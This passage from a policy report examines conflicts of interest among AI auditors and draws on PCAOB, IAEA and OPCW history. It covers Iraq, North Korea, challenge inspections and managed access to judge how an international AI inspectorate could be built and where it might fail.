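Auditing rules commonly treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A specialist firm that audited all six signatories for equal fees, and had no other clients, would get 16.7% of its fees from each, which is above both thresholds. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher threshold because there are so few companies to audit.

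Even an evaluator that takes no fee from a lab may lose access to the lab's next model if it upsets the lab. Many of the people best qualified to audit AI companies own shares in them because they used to work there. Brundage and colleagues would bar these people from leading an audit of a company whose shares they own, but would let them do narrow technical work if they disclosed the holding.

Outside auditors also face a political objection. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. People who worried early about dangerous AI are overrepresented among those who learned to test for it, so an auditor without ties to the movement may also have less experience.

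Several of the people calling for stricter rules would gain from them. Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Desai (2026) argues that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She wants minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation, which would presumably help firms like hers compete with non-profits like METR. Fortune disclosed her interest, and her criticism of the accord is correct despite it. The proposal from Brundage and colleagues involves a milder conflict of interest, since some of its contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would do the audits.

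Under several of the alternatives, someone other than the audited company would pay the auditor. Insurers could hire auditors, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk, or a regulator could pay them from a levy on developers. The levy would be small. For a developer that had just reached the FRONTIER Act's $10 billion threshold, 0.15% of its AI spending would cover a $5 million audit every year. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on this by the end of 2026. That is also the accord's deadline for hiring auditors, but under the accord each company chooses its own.

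### Checking the auditors

After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the model for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose. The PCAOB sets auditing standards, inspects firms' work and can fine or ban them. A levy on listed companies provides most of its funding, so neither the auditors nor their clients can cut that funding because the PCAOB is strict.

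The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of US public companies, has not eliminated poor audits. In 2023 its inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors deliberately select many risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, and critics complain that the process rewards box-ticking. But outside inspectors now review firms' working papers, and their findings give a measure of how often audits fall short. Nobody can produce a comparable figure for AI audits.

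Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board it created published its first inspection reports on the four largest accounting firms 25 months later, in August 2004. That board could recruit from a large profession with decades of written standards. An AI board would have far fewer audits to inspect, but it would have to write most of its standards from scratch and compete with auditors and labs for the same few hundred people. As a non-profit, it could pay more than the government does. Brundage and colleagues would also let several governments appoint its members, which would make the board harder for any one government to control but probably slower to set up.

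The board's most useful tool would be repeat audits, which would not need a law. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving a second auditor the same access as the first to see whether it reaches the same conclusion. Anthropic already works with more than one evaluator, so it could ask two of them the same question without telling either what the other found.

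## How the IAEA was built and what it missed

The IAEA, the model for the "IAEA for AI" proposals, took four and a half years to get from its founding statute to its first inspection. America's audit oversight board published its first reports in less than half that time. The IAEA then took another 29 years to learn that a country it regularly inspected had a secret nuclear weapons programme. Politics caused most of the delay before the first inspection, and an AI inspectorate founded in friendlier conditions could avoid it. The delay in discovering the weapons programme came from a deliberate limit on what inspectors could see, and the governments that negotiate AI inspections will have similar reasons to want one.

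Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* gives the fullest account. He helped negotiate the agency's statute as a South African diplomat, then ran its external relations until 1981. The IAEA published the book, but Fischer doesn't hide the agency's failures.

### From a speech to a statute

Governments had tried to create an international nuclear authority before the IAEA. In June 1946 the United States proposed one that would own and run every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, with inspectors to look for secret work. The Soviet Union rejected this as a limit on its sovereignty. Western experts spent 1947 filling in the details anyway, including who would own uranium ore before it was mined. In the IAEA's *International Atomic Energy Agency*, a collection of memoirs, the French chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt recalls that the Soviet representative watched them with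 amusement. The UN commission in charge gave up in 1948 after more than 200 meetings.

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a much smaller plan, in which countries with nuclear material would give some of it to an international agency to store and hand out for electricity, medicine and farming. One attraction, he said, was that this could begin before anyone agreed on a worldwide inspection system.

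The Soviet Union at first demanded a promise not to use the hydrogen bomb, so the United States began drafting a statute with its allies and the main uranium producers. The Soviet Union joined the talks in 1955, and 81 countries approved the text in October 1956. It took effect on 29 July 1957, after 18 of them had ratified it. This first stage, from proposal to legal existence, took three years and eight months. Nearly all of that time went to diplomacy, since nobody was waiting for an instrument or a method.

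The agency's original purpose had largely disappeared by then. Uranium was plentiful, and nuclear power was further from competitive than Eisenhower had thought, so few countries needed the agency's supplies. Fischer recalled in *Looking back* that the agency started out with "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard", and that this lasted into the next decade.

### Four and a half years to the first inspection

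The agency's board of governors held long and often bitter meetings in 1958. India and other developing countries expected a great deal from nuclear power and distrusted foreign controls on programmes they had barely started. The Soviet Union likened safeguards to a "spider's web" that would trap poor countries and hold back their science, according to *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007). In June 1958 India proposed that the agency delay setting up a safeguards division. The board rejected this by 17 votes to 6, and the division got its first member the next month.

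By the summer of 1959 the division had five professional staff, only one of whom had direct experience of accounting for nuclear material. Carlos Büchler, who joined that July and became the first designated inspector, had worked on research reactors. The United States had dropped a bomb that worked by squeezing its core on Nagasaki in 1945, but Büchler remembered a senior colleague explaining that such a bomb was impossible because metals cannot be compressed. The division had nothing to inspect, so it mostly drafted rules.

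Canada and Japan tried to give the IAEA something to inspect. Canada supplied three tons of uranium for JRR-3, a small Japanese research reactor, for one dollar, and in January 1959 the agency's board approved safeguards for the reactor and its fuel by 16 votes to 2. But Japan then asked the agency to exempt the uranium, as the agreement allowed, so the inspectors lost their first chance to practise.

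The IAEA's board approved a general safeguards system on 31 January 1961. *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961) required countries to keep agreed records, send regular reports and tell the agency within 48 hours if nuclear material went missing. Inspectors could compare a plant with its approved design, audit its records, and measure and sample its material. The system covered only small research facilities and reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts. It exempted countries with less than ten tons of natural uranium, and most reactors below three megawatts.

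One of those exemptions led to the first inspection. Norway asked the agency to exempt NORA, a tiny experimental reactor, and the agency agreed on condition that it could first confirm the reactor's size. In February 1962 Büchler and his director went to Norway, confirmed the size and cabled Vienna, and the agency never inspected NORA again.

The IAEA carried out its first inspection about four and a half years after it legally came into existence, and that inspection had little technical content. More substantial work began in June 1962, when the United States let the agency practice inspections at four American reactors. By the end of 1963 the agency had eight agreements in force, covering about 24 installations.

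The board wrote some rules while the great powers were quarrelling and others after they had stopped, so its record helps to separate political delay from technical delay.

| Rules | Time from start to approval | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors below 100 megawatts | 20 months, May 1959 to January 1961 | India and the Soviet Union against; France lukewarm |
| Reactors of any size | 12 months, February 1963 to February 1964 | No votes against on the board |
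| Rewrite of the whole system | 12 months, February 1964 to February 1965 | Two abstentions on the board |
| Whole national nuclear industries, for the NPT | 9 months, June 1970 to March 1971 | A French reservation about costs, later withdrawn |

The NPT rules took less than half as long as the first set, even though they were far more ambitious and 48 countries took part in drafting them. Some of the improvement came from building on the earlier rules.

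The Soviet Union changed its position on safeguards in June 1963, when its governor surprised the board by saying his country had always considered them the agency's most important task. Relations with Washington had improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and Moscow had come to regret helping China towards a bomb. Fischer thinks the underlying reason was that the Soviet Union wanted West Germany's growing nuclear programme monitored. Work on safeguards moved quickly once each superpower had a country it wanted the agency to inspect.

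Before 1962, shortages of staff and technique did little to delay the agency, because the inspectors it had were idle. Having little to inspect delayed it more, but this was also partly political, since the United States had chosen to send its nuclear exports through other channels.

### The inspectors who were already there

By the end of 1959 the United States had cooperation agreements with 42 countries. The agreements required safeguards, which American officials at first applied themselves. Six Western European countries had founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, by treaty in 1957. They wanted American fuel and technology, so they gave Euratom an inspection system that met the conditions the United States attached. That system was operating by 1958, when the IAEA still had none.

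Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first director general and a former US congressman, tried to persuade Washington not to let Euratom inspect its own members. The American governor on the IAEA's board warned that if Euratom did so, "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". Eisenhower and the State Department sided with Euratom because they wanted a united Western Europe with Germany firmly inside it. The US agreement with Euratom took effect in February 1959 and kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978.

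For several years these arrangements provided most of the checks on nuclear exports, and the Americans who ran them later taught the IAEA their methods. Büchler credits US inspectors with showing his team how to account for nuclear material, audit records and take inventory, and says the agency was still using improved versions of those methods in the 1990s.

They also held the IAEA back. Euratom took most of the agency's potential customers in Europe. The Soviet Union had little reason to help build an inspectorate that could not enter West Germany, so it sided with the critics of safeguards until 1963.

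The IAEA's statute gave it the authority to inspect, but it took over most of its early inspection work from the United States. From the mid-1960s, Washington insisted on IAEA inspections in new or amended agreements with every partner outside Euratom. All of them except Japan objected strenuously at first, because they knew the American inspectors and got on with them, while the IAEA might send someone from a hostile country. They gave way because they needed American fuel.

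Merging the IAEA and Euratom inspectorates in Western Europe was slow. Euratom at first wanted to apply the NPT's safeguards itself, with the IAEA only making spot checks. They signed an agreement in 1973 that took effect in 1977, but they were still settling arrangements for important plants in March 1979. Even then they duplicated each other's work. Fischer reports that by the early 1990s one fuel plant in the European Union was getting at least three times as much inspection as a similar plant in Japan.

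### A week's notice

The IAEA's board took 18 months to write the rules that governed its inspectors from June 1961. The rules show how strange governments found the idea of foreign officials touring their most advanced laboratories. The agency had to give at least a week's notice of any inspection, unless it followed an incident. The notice named the inspectors, the time and place of their arrival, and the items they would check.

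The host government chose where inspectors entered and left the country and which routes they took. It could send its own officials with them if this caused no undue delay. It could also reject any inspector beforehand or withdraw its approval later. An operator with something to hide would have had seven days to move it and would have known which items the inspectors planned to check.

These terms suited the agency's job at the time, which was to confirm that a known quantity of fuel was still in a known reactor. A reactor core is hard to hide in a week, and its owner had usually asked for the fuel. The terms would have been useless for finding a secret plant, which the agency had not been asked to do.

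MIRI's draft treaty would give a country 24 hours to open a suspect site. The IAEA has made some of its visits about as quickly. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* describes access within 24 hours, and in some cases within two, which the agency used 183 times that year.

### Why inspectors saw only declared plants

The NPT took effect on 5 March 1970. Members without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, so the IAEA needed a system for whole countries instead of single reactors. Countries that had already ratified the treaty had to start negotiating their safeguards agreements within 180 days and finish them within another 18 months.

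West Germany and Japan had large nuclear industries and no nuclear weapons. They worried about industrial espionage because they would have to admit foreign inspectors while their competitors in the United States, Britain and France would not. The treaty would have been worth little without them, so they had a strong bargaining position. They wanted fewer human inspectors, more instruments and a fixed limit on where inspectors could go.

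Under the 1971 system, inspectors on a routine visit would check nuclear material, but not equipment, and only at places the government had declared. Inside each plant, they would go only to "strategic points" that the government and the agency had agreed on in advance.

Engineers at a West German research centre in Karlsruhe supplied much of the technical reasoning, which was respectable. They treated a plant, or part of one, as an account called a material balance area. If it starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg, it should then hold 120 kg. If a stocktake finds 119.2 kg, 0.8 kg is "material unaccounted for", and inspectors have to decide whether measurement error could explain the gap. If inspectors can measure everything that enters, leaves and stays, they don't need to see the rest of the building.

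Nuclear material accounting works well for material that passes through the accounts. The agency had tested the approach in 1967 at a reprocessing plant in New York State, where ten inspectors followed ten tons of used fuel and less than 0.3% went unaccounted for. But a country that fed undeclared uranium into an undeclared plant would leave no trace in its accounts. Baker and colleagues set four goals for AI verification, the last of which was to rule out hidden clusters. The routine inspections of 1971 could not have ruled out hidden nuclear plants.

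The agreements also let the agency ask for a "special inspection" anywhere in a country if it doubted that the government had declared all its peaceful nuclear material, as required. If the government refused, the board could order it to comply and report it to the UN Security Council. But the agency never used this power at an undeclared site before the 1990s. It would have needed to know where to look, and governments with spy satellites were unwilling to share what they saw.

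### People and money

Fischer's figures for the IAEA's regular budget and total staff show that it grew slowly before the NPT and quickly afterwards. The safeguards column also uses his figures, except for the number of inspectors in October 1981, which comes from *International Atomic Energy Authority* in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, and the number of installations under safeguards in 1987, which comes from the IAEA.

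| Year | Regular budget | Total staff | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | $5.2 million | 424 | Five professional staff |
| 1965 | $7.9 million | 648 | $354,000 |
| 1970 | $12.3 million | 1,081 | $1.3 million; agreements covering 82 installations |
| 1980 | $78.9 million | 1,597 | 133 inspectors and 789 installations in 1981 |
| 1990 | $173.7 million | 2,175 | 905 installations in 1987 |
| 1995 | $251.2 million | 2,295 | |

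Safeguards took only 4% of the regular budget in 1965 and 10% in 1970. The agency held its first training course for inspectors in 1969, seven years after it began inspecting. Although American prices roughly doubled in the 1970s, the budget still grew about threefold in real terms.

The growth didn't last. In the mid-1980s the largest contributors began pressing for budgets that rose only with inflation, and the safeguards budget mostly followed that rule for decades. When the agency also had to look for undeclared activity, it needed savings elsewhere. Between 1991 and 1995 it cut its inspections in the European Union's non-nuclear-weapon states from about 3,000 person-days a year to 1,200. Plant closures accounted for about 700 of the days saved, and a new agreement to share work with Euratom presumably accounted for most of the rest.

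heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* puts the present inspectorate at 350 people. The IAEA (2025) reports more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 facilities in 2024. That is roughly one inspector for every four facilities, compared with one for every six in 1981. Inspectors spent more than 14,000 days on site in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or about 40 days each if there were 350 of them. The rest of the job includes travel, analysis and paperwork, so anyone planning an inspectorate by counting site visits would hire far too few people.

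### Iraq

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969, and its safeguards agreement took effect in February 1972. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they saw 4 of the site's 85 structures: two research reactors, a fuel store and a pilot fuel plant. A high earth bank hid much of the rest, including buildings where Iraqi scientists worked on nuclear weapons.

Iraq's weapons programme apparently began in 1981. Iraq pursued three methods of enriching uranium, using material it had not declared, and worked on a bomb design. By an unofficial French estimate, the programme employed about 20,000 people at more than 30 sites and would have cost $15 billion in an industrialised country. The declared fuel stayed where Iraq said it was, so the agency's inspectors kept finding nothing wrong. After the 1991 war, inspectors found all of that fuel untouched.

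The agency also misjudged how often to inspect the reactors it knew about, because it based the number of visits to each one on the material held there alone. Its planning figure for one bomb was 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. Neither Iraqi reactor held that much, so each got two visits a year, even though together they held more than 25 kg. Documents that emerged in 1995 showed that in 1991 the Iraqi government had planned to take all of this fuel just after an inspection and make a single bomb from it.

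Fischer thinks the IAEA should have added up the material in the whole country, which would have meant at least four visits a year and cut the longest possible wait for discovery from six months to three. The agency could have done this without a new treaty.

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 led to the programme's exposure. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out, the Security Council demanded in April 1991 that Iraq disarm. It asked the IAEA to deal with nuclear weapons and a new UN commission to deal with chemical and biological ones. The agency's inspectors could now go anywhere in Iraq without notice. An Iraqi defector had described an enrichment programme, and the United States told the inspectors which sites to search. At one of them, in June 1991, the inspectors watched Iraqis drive away lorries loaded with enrichment equipment. On 18 July the IAEA's board declared Iraq in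 violation of its agreement with the agency, the first time it had made such a finding.

By the end of October, after seven inspections, the agency had found all three enrichment efforts and proof of the bomb design. In less than six months, it had uncovered what its routine inspections had missed for ten years. It brought in outside experts, but the main differences from the routine inspections were free access and intelligence supplied by others.

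Some of the criticism of the IAEA that followed was unfair. Intelligence agencies with far more money had also apparently missed the scale of Iraq's programme, and Western governments had tended to favour Iraq during its war with Iran in the 1980s. Fischer doubts that Iraq could have hidden its two enormous enrichment plants for long once they were running. In 1992 a group of weapon designers judged that Iraq had been at least three years from a crude bomb. However, the inspection system played no part in stopping the programme, and Iraq might have built a bomb if it had not invaded Kuwait.

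### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and should have had a safeguards agreement within 18 months. It brought one into force in April 1992, nearly five years late. The next month it sent the agency a list of its nuclear material, which included less than 100 grams of plutonium, all of which it said it had extracted in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces in the plant for traces of radioactive material. Laboratories in Vienna and the United States found that the waste did not match the plutonium and that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. North Korea must therefore have had more plutonium than it had declared, but nobody could tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

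The United States then gave the agency satellite pictures of two structures that looked like waste stores and were missing from the list. Somebody had planted trees to disguise them. Waste from the stores could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made, so the director general, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, saying the buildings were military.

The board backed Blix on 25 February 1993. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the board found the country in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council. The Council only invited North Korea to comply. In May 1994 North Korean operators quickly removed about 8,000 fuel rods from a reactor and mixed up the evidence of how long it had been running. That October the United States agreed to arrange fuel oil and two new power reactors in exchange for a freeze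 on the programme, and the agency's visit to the waste stores had to wait at least five years.

Within nine months of receiving North Korea's declaration, the agency had shown that it was false, using new laboratory methods and help from one government's satellites. The agreed response to a finding, the last of the parts a verification body needs, then failed. The board and the Security Council had the facts, but no one was willing to risk war to enforce the agency's right of access. North Korea eventually left the treaty and built nuclear weapons.

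### Six years to repair the rules

Blix told the board in July 1991 that the agency could find secret programmes if it had intelligence about where to look, the right to go there at short notice, and the Security Council's backing. The agency could act on some of this straight away. The board reaffirmed the agency's right to carry out special inspections, and governments began to share intelligence. Inspectors also made more use of environmental sampling, which can identify uranium or plutonium in specks weighing less than a trillionth of a gram.

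The agency needed new legal authority for routine access beyond the strategic points. The secretariat called its reform plan "Programme 93 + 2" because it began in 1993 and the staff expected to present proposals two years later. They did so on time, but the board then set up a committee to draft the legal text, and the committee met 55 times. Some European Union countries complained that the new inspections would expose commercial secrets, raise constitutional problems and burden countries without nuclear weapons but not countries that had them. Countries had made much the same complaints in 1970.

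The board approved the Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997, nearly six years after it found Iraq in violation. Under the protocol, a country tells the agency much more about its nuclear activities. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site and factories that make parts for enrichment plants, even if the buildings and factories contain no nuclear material. At Tuwaitha, the protocol would have let inspectors ask to see the other 81 structures.

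How long the IAEA took to become able to find undeclared activity depends on the starting point. Counting from its first inspection in 1962, the agency took 31 years to challenge North Korea over undeclared plutonium and 37 years to reach its first conclusion, in 1999, that a country had declared everything. Counting from July 1991, when it knew that it had to look for hidden activity, those steps took 19 months and about eight years.

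The shorter figures better indicate how long the work itself takes, though even they depend on cooperation. South Africa, which joined the NPT in 1991 after giving up its weapons, told inspectors they could go anywhere at any time, within reason. The agency carried out its first full check there that a declaration was complete. The methods that worked in South Africa had little chance of working in North Korea.

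Each country decides whether to accept the protocol. By 30 June 2025, 28 years after the board approved it, the protocol was in force in only 144 of the 191 countries with safeguards agreements (IAEA, 2025). Iran signed it in December 2003 and for a time applied it voluntarily, but never brought it into force. The agency stopped all its verification work in Iran when Israel began attacking nuclear sites there in June 2025 (IAEA, 2025). By that November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but had not yet resumed full inspections (IAEA, 2025).

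## How the OPCW was built and where it stalled

The OPCW's first inspection began 33 days after its founding treaty took effect, compared with four and a half years for the IAEA, because governments did most of the preparation before the treaty was binding. They were much slower to declare what they had, and no member has used the OPCW's strongest tool, the challenge inspection.

### Four years of preparation

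Governments had discussed a ban on chemical weapons in Geneva since the late 1960s. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which they agreed on in 1992, forbids members to make, keep or use such weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. It was the first arms control treaty both to ban a whole class of weapons and to tackle their spread, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The convention was to take effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it.

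| Date | Event | Time since signature |
|---|---|---|
| April 1984 | The United States presents a draft treaty | |
| September 1992 | Negotiators finish the text | |
| 13 January 1993 | Signing begins in Paris; signatories set up a Preparatory Commission | |
| 31 October 1996 | The 65th country ratifies | 3 years 9 months |
| January 1997 | 148 trainee inspectors start their course | 4 years |
| 29 April 1997 | The convention enters into force | 4 years 3 months |
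| 1 June 1997 | The first inspection begins, in the United States | 4 years 4 months |

Counting from the American draft, the convention took 13 years to become binding, more than three times as long as the IAEA's statute took after Eisenhower's speech. The OPCW's first inspection came four years and four months after the convention was signed, while the IAEA's visit to Norway came five years and four months after its statute was approved. By that measure the OPCW was only a year faster, and most of its apparent speed comes from starting the count at entry into force.

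In between, the Preparatory Commission grew to 162 member states, held 16 sessions and took every decision by consensus. Twenty expert groups worked on verification and related technical matters, according to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Final Report* (1997). They wrote guidelines for inspecting destruction plants, safety rules for inspectors, and a procedure for host countries to examine the inspectors' equipment at the border. The Commission bought about 15,000 items of equipment after agreeing on specifications, and opened a laboratory near The Hague in September 1996.

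It also began testing national laboratories, because the OPCW would need independent ones to analyse its samples. Each laboratory had to identify the chemicals in the samples it received, and had to do well in three consecutive tests to qualify. In the second official test, in 1996, only 8 of 23 laboratories identified everything, and in the third, in spring 1997, 11 of 26 did. By the end of 1997, seven had met all the criteria. These were mostly specialist laboratories that their governments had chosen to enter.

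Governments would not pay for a full staff until they knew when the convention would start. The Commission therefore ran with 123 posts until the 65th ratification, when a second budget took effect and the number rose to 229. It had filled 175 of them by mid-April 1997. A total of 135 trainee inspectors finished a 20-week course that included trial inspections in seven countries. The OPCW hired 111 of them at entry into force. The other 24 came from countries that had not yet ratified, and it hired 14 of them later in the year.

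The Commission's budgets totaled about 146 million guilders, or roughly $80 million. Two weeks before the convention took effect, 97 member states still owed a combined 37% of the second budget.

The Commission's work was not quick, but doing it while governments were waiting for ratifications anyway probably saved years compared with starting in April 1997. The wait also gave the Commission time it needed. It had planned for a start as early as January 1995, but by then it had no laboratory and had not agreed its financial or safety rules, which it adopted only in 1996. With a firm deadline it might have worked faster, so four years is better read as an upper limit on the time the technical work required than as an estimate of it.

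Hiring and training could not start much before the 65th ratification fixed the date on which the treaty would take effect. The seven months from that ratification to the first inspection are therefore the best measure of how quickly an organisation with its rules already written can put trained inspectors on site.

Consensus also let the Commission postpone its hardest disputes. The OPCW's first conference, in May 1997, approved more than 70 decisions, most of which the Commission had already taken, according to the Arms Control Association. Kelle's *Setting Up the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* explains that the conference also had to address the issues the Commission had left open. One was how to judge whether shells made between 1925 and 1946 were still usable, which affects how strictly inspectors must check them. Members had not settled it by the end of 2002.

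### The first seven months

The conference appointed José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, as director-general on 13 May, the Acronym Institute reported. Less than three weeks later, the first inspection began at an American plant that was already destroying chemical weapons when the convention took effect. The inspectors knew the site and did not need to search for anything, the host wanted the visit, and the treaty required that they have access throughout the destruction.

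The convention gave the OPCW six months to visit every declared weapons site and every declared plant handling the most dangerous chemicals. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (1997), Bustani called this requirement "extremely onerous" but said his staff had largely met it. By the end of 1997 they had completed 125 inspections in 22 countries. The OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998) shows that inspectors spent 77% of their days on site in the United States, mostly watching the destruction of chemical weapons.

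Each OPCW inspector averaged the equivalent of 117 days a year on site, close to the 120 that the organization's health and safety staff recommended. An IAEA inspector today averages about 40. Much of the difference is probably because OPCW teams lived near the destruction plants and took turns watching them, while IAEA inspectors make short visits to many sites.

Checking known weapons went well, if slowly. The convention set a 2007 deadline for destroying all of them, and the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. By then OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes. But this work took up most of their time, including two-thirds of all inspector days up to the end of 2002, and left less for inspecting the chemical industry, where a country might start making new weapons.

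### Missing declarations

Every member had to send in its first declaration within 30 days, but only 31 of 87 did. By the end of 1997, 73 of 105 members had declared, and many of those declarations were incomplete. Almost 30% were still outstanding at the end of 1999. The OPCW's *Consolidated Unclassified Verification Implementation Report* (2003) attributes the delays mostly to countries that lacked the necessary laws or had not prepared. In 2000 the OPCW began giving technical support to members that needed it, and by the end of 2002 it had declarations from 142 of 147.

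The most damaging gap was in the American declaration. The United States reported on its military sites in May 1997, but it could not make private companies report until Congress passed a law. *At One Year, CWC Progress Tempered by Limited Transparency* (Leklem, 1998) describes how the Senate quickly passed a version, which the House then attached to an unrelated bill on sanctions against Russian firms. Congress passed the law in October 1998, and the government submitted the industry declarations in 2000, almost three years late.

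Because of this delay, several countries reportedly slowed their own ratifications, and the OPCW expected that by late 1998 just three countries would bear the burden of inspections for one class of chemical plant. As Leklem reported, the United States suspected that Iran had chemical weapons and that India's declaration had left out work on nerve agents, but the US breach weakened its standing to press either country.

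Planners had also expected far more plants than members declared. The 1997 budget assumed 950 sites handling chemicals on the convention's second list, which have some commercial uses but could help make weapons, and members declared 265. They declared 394 of an assumed 1,500 sites for the third list, which covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, and 3,589 of an assumed 15,000 other chemical plants. Some members thought the missing declarations explained most of the difference, while others thought countries had overlooked sites they should have reported, but nobody had enough data to tell.

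Trade records did not help much. When the OPCW compared exporters' and importers' declarations, it could not reconcile about nine in ten transfers of chemicals on the second and third lists. Some figures for the same trade differed by a factor of ten or more. Most of these countries were trying to comply, and a deliberate cheat could easily have hidden among their errors. The register of AI chips that several proposals rely on would probably have similar trouble in its early years.

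### Secrecy

Governments accepted inspections of their chemical industries only because the convention promised to protect commercial and military secrets. Keeping that promise slowed the inspectorate from the start. The OPCW had planned to store declarations in an electronic system, but a security audit by experts from five countries led it to wait until the system was better protected. Staff spent 1997 copying and filing paper, which nobody had budgeted for. Some member states added to the work by marking documents as more secret than necessary.

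The instruments caused a harder problem because, used normally, they would reveal a company's secret ingredients. The standard tool for identifying chemicals is a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, which separates a sample into its components and identifies each by the masses of its fragments. The OPCW developed a "blinded" version that reports only chemicals in an approved database. But at the end of 1997 the database held mass data on fewer than 10% of the relevant chemicals, so a blinded instrument would probably have missed most of the chemicals inspectors were looking for.

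The OPCW took no analytical equipment on any inspection that year. Any sample tests used the host's instruments, and inspectors either ran them or watched. Host countries also restricted the use of other approved equipment in 37 of the 125 inspections. A background paper that the OPCW prepared for its first review conference, in 2003, found that inspectors had used the OPCW's own analytical equipment in only one of about 500 inspections of the chemical industry and other permitted facilities.

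This mattered little at the destruction plants, where the host had already admitted to having sarin, but it was a serious weakness in industry inspections, where sampling might reveal something the company had not declared. Any AI inspectorate would face the same compromise if its instruments had to confirm that a company's code is permitted without showing the code to the inspectors.

### Money, the director-general and the seven-year rule

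In its first year the OPCW failed to spend 41% of its budget. Members paid late, so it put off hiring and buying equipment. When the money arrived in the last months of the year, it had too few staff in personnel and purchasing to spend it. By the end of the year, 47 of the 105 members had paid nothing, although their shares came to only 4.4% of the total.

By 2001 the OPCW had the staff but not the money for its full programme. Its members wanted budgets that barely grew even as salaries rose, and they were slow to pay their dues and to reimburse the cost of inspecting their weapons sites. The OPCW cut its programme and carried out far fewer inspections than it had planned. It cut industry inspections heavily because visits to destruction plants had to continue for as long as the plants were running.

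The dispute over money became part of a dispute over Bustani. The United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and wanted him removed. He said it objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have meant inspections there while the US government was considering a war. In April 2002 a special conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, less than two years after members had reappointed him without opposition. An international labour tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get the job back. Whether or not he managed the organisation badly, his successors know that a large contributor can get a director-general removed.

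Members also decided against career-long employment at the OPCW. The Preparatory Commission's experts chose three-year contracts in January 1996, according to the OPCW's *Index of Official Documents of the Preparatory Commission*, and members later limited most staff to seven years of total service. The limit spreads jobs among countries and stops officials from becoming entrenched. But Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, say it is causing a brain drain. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors and must replace roughly 14 a year because of the limit, and each newcomer needs months of training. Members have since had to allow exceptions for some experienced staff.

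For AI inspectors, the seven-year limit on tenure might matter less than the pay. Andersson Sundén and Leklem's team put inspectors' salaries at the OPCW and IAEA at $80,000 to $130,000, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers working on frontier AI. Few such engineers would stay long enough to reach the limit.

### The inspection nobody has asked for

Under the convention, a suspected country has no right to refuse a challenge inspection. The OPCW gives it at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. The country then has up to 108 hours to let them inside the site, so it could have five days' warning. To stop an inspection, at least 31 of the 41 members of the OPCW's executive council must vote against it within 12 hours, whereas a single member could block one under MIRI's draft AI treaty.

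In 1984 the United States proposed a stronger version, with inspections at any time and place. Its military and intelligence agencies later worried about what foreign inspectors might see, and the negotiators settled on "managed access", which lets the host remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers before the inspectors come in. These precautions are reasonable for chemistry, since a nerve agent can still leave traces in a drain, but they would leave little for an inspector to examine when looking for a forbidden AI training run.

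No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, partly because the accuser takes most of the risk. It has to name a site and explain its suspicion, which may expose its spies. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can say it has been cleared. If the council judges the request to be an abuse, it can make the accuser pay for it.

In the early years, many states that might have accused others were in breach themselves. In December 1997, Bustani asked members whether a state that had not complied should be able to challenge another. The 1998 American law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from sending samples abroad. The convention allows no such refusal, so other countries could cite the law as an excuse to do the same.

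Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states don't use challenge inspections when the suspect has a great-power patron. For AI, they propose that unusual computing activity automatically trigger inspections, so that no government has to make an accusation. This addresses the right problem, but the same patrons would have to agree to the triggers.

Arms Control Law's *Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention* explains that members also have options short of an inspection. They can question the suspected state directly or through the executive council, and they can call for a special conference if they remain unsatisfied after 60 days. After the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to identify the nerve agent and did not request an inspection in Russia. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification. A search of Russian laboratories would have been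 slower and much less certain to find anything.

Defenders of challenge inspections argue that the threat of one is enough to deter cheating. That may be true of some countries, but there is no good way to test it, and after nearly three decades without a challenge inspection, the first request would seem drastic.

### Syria

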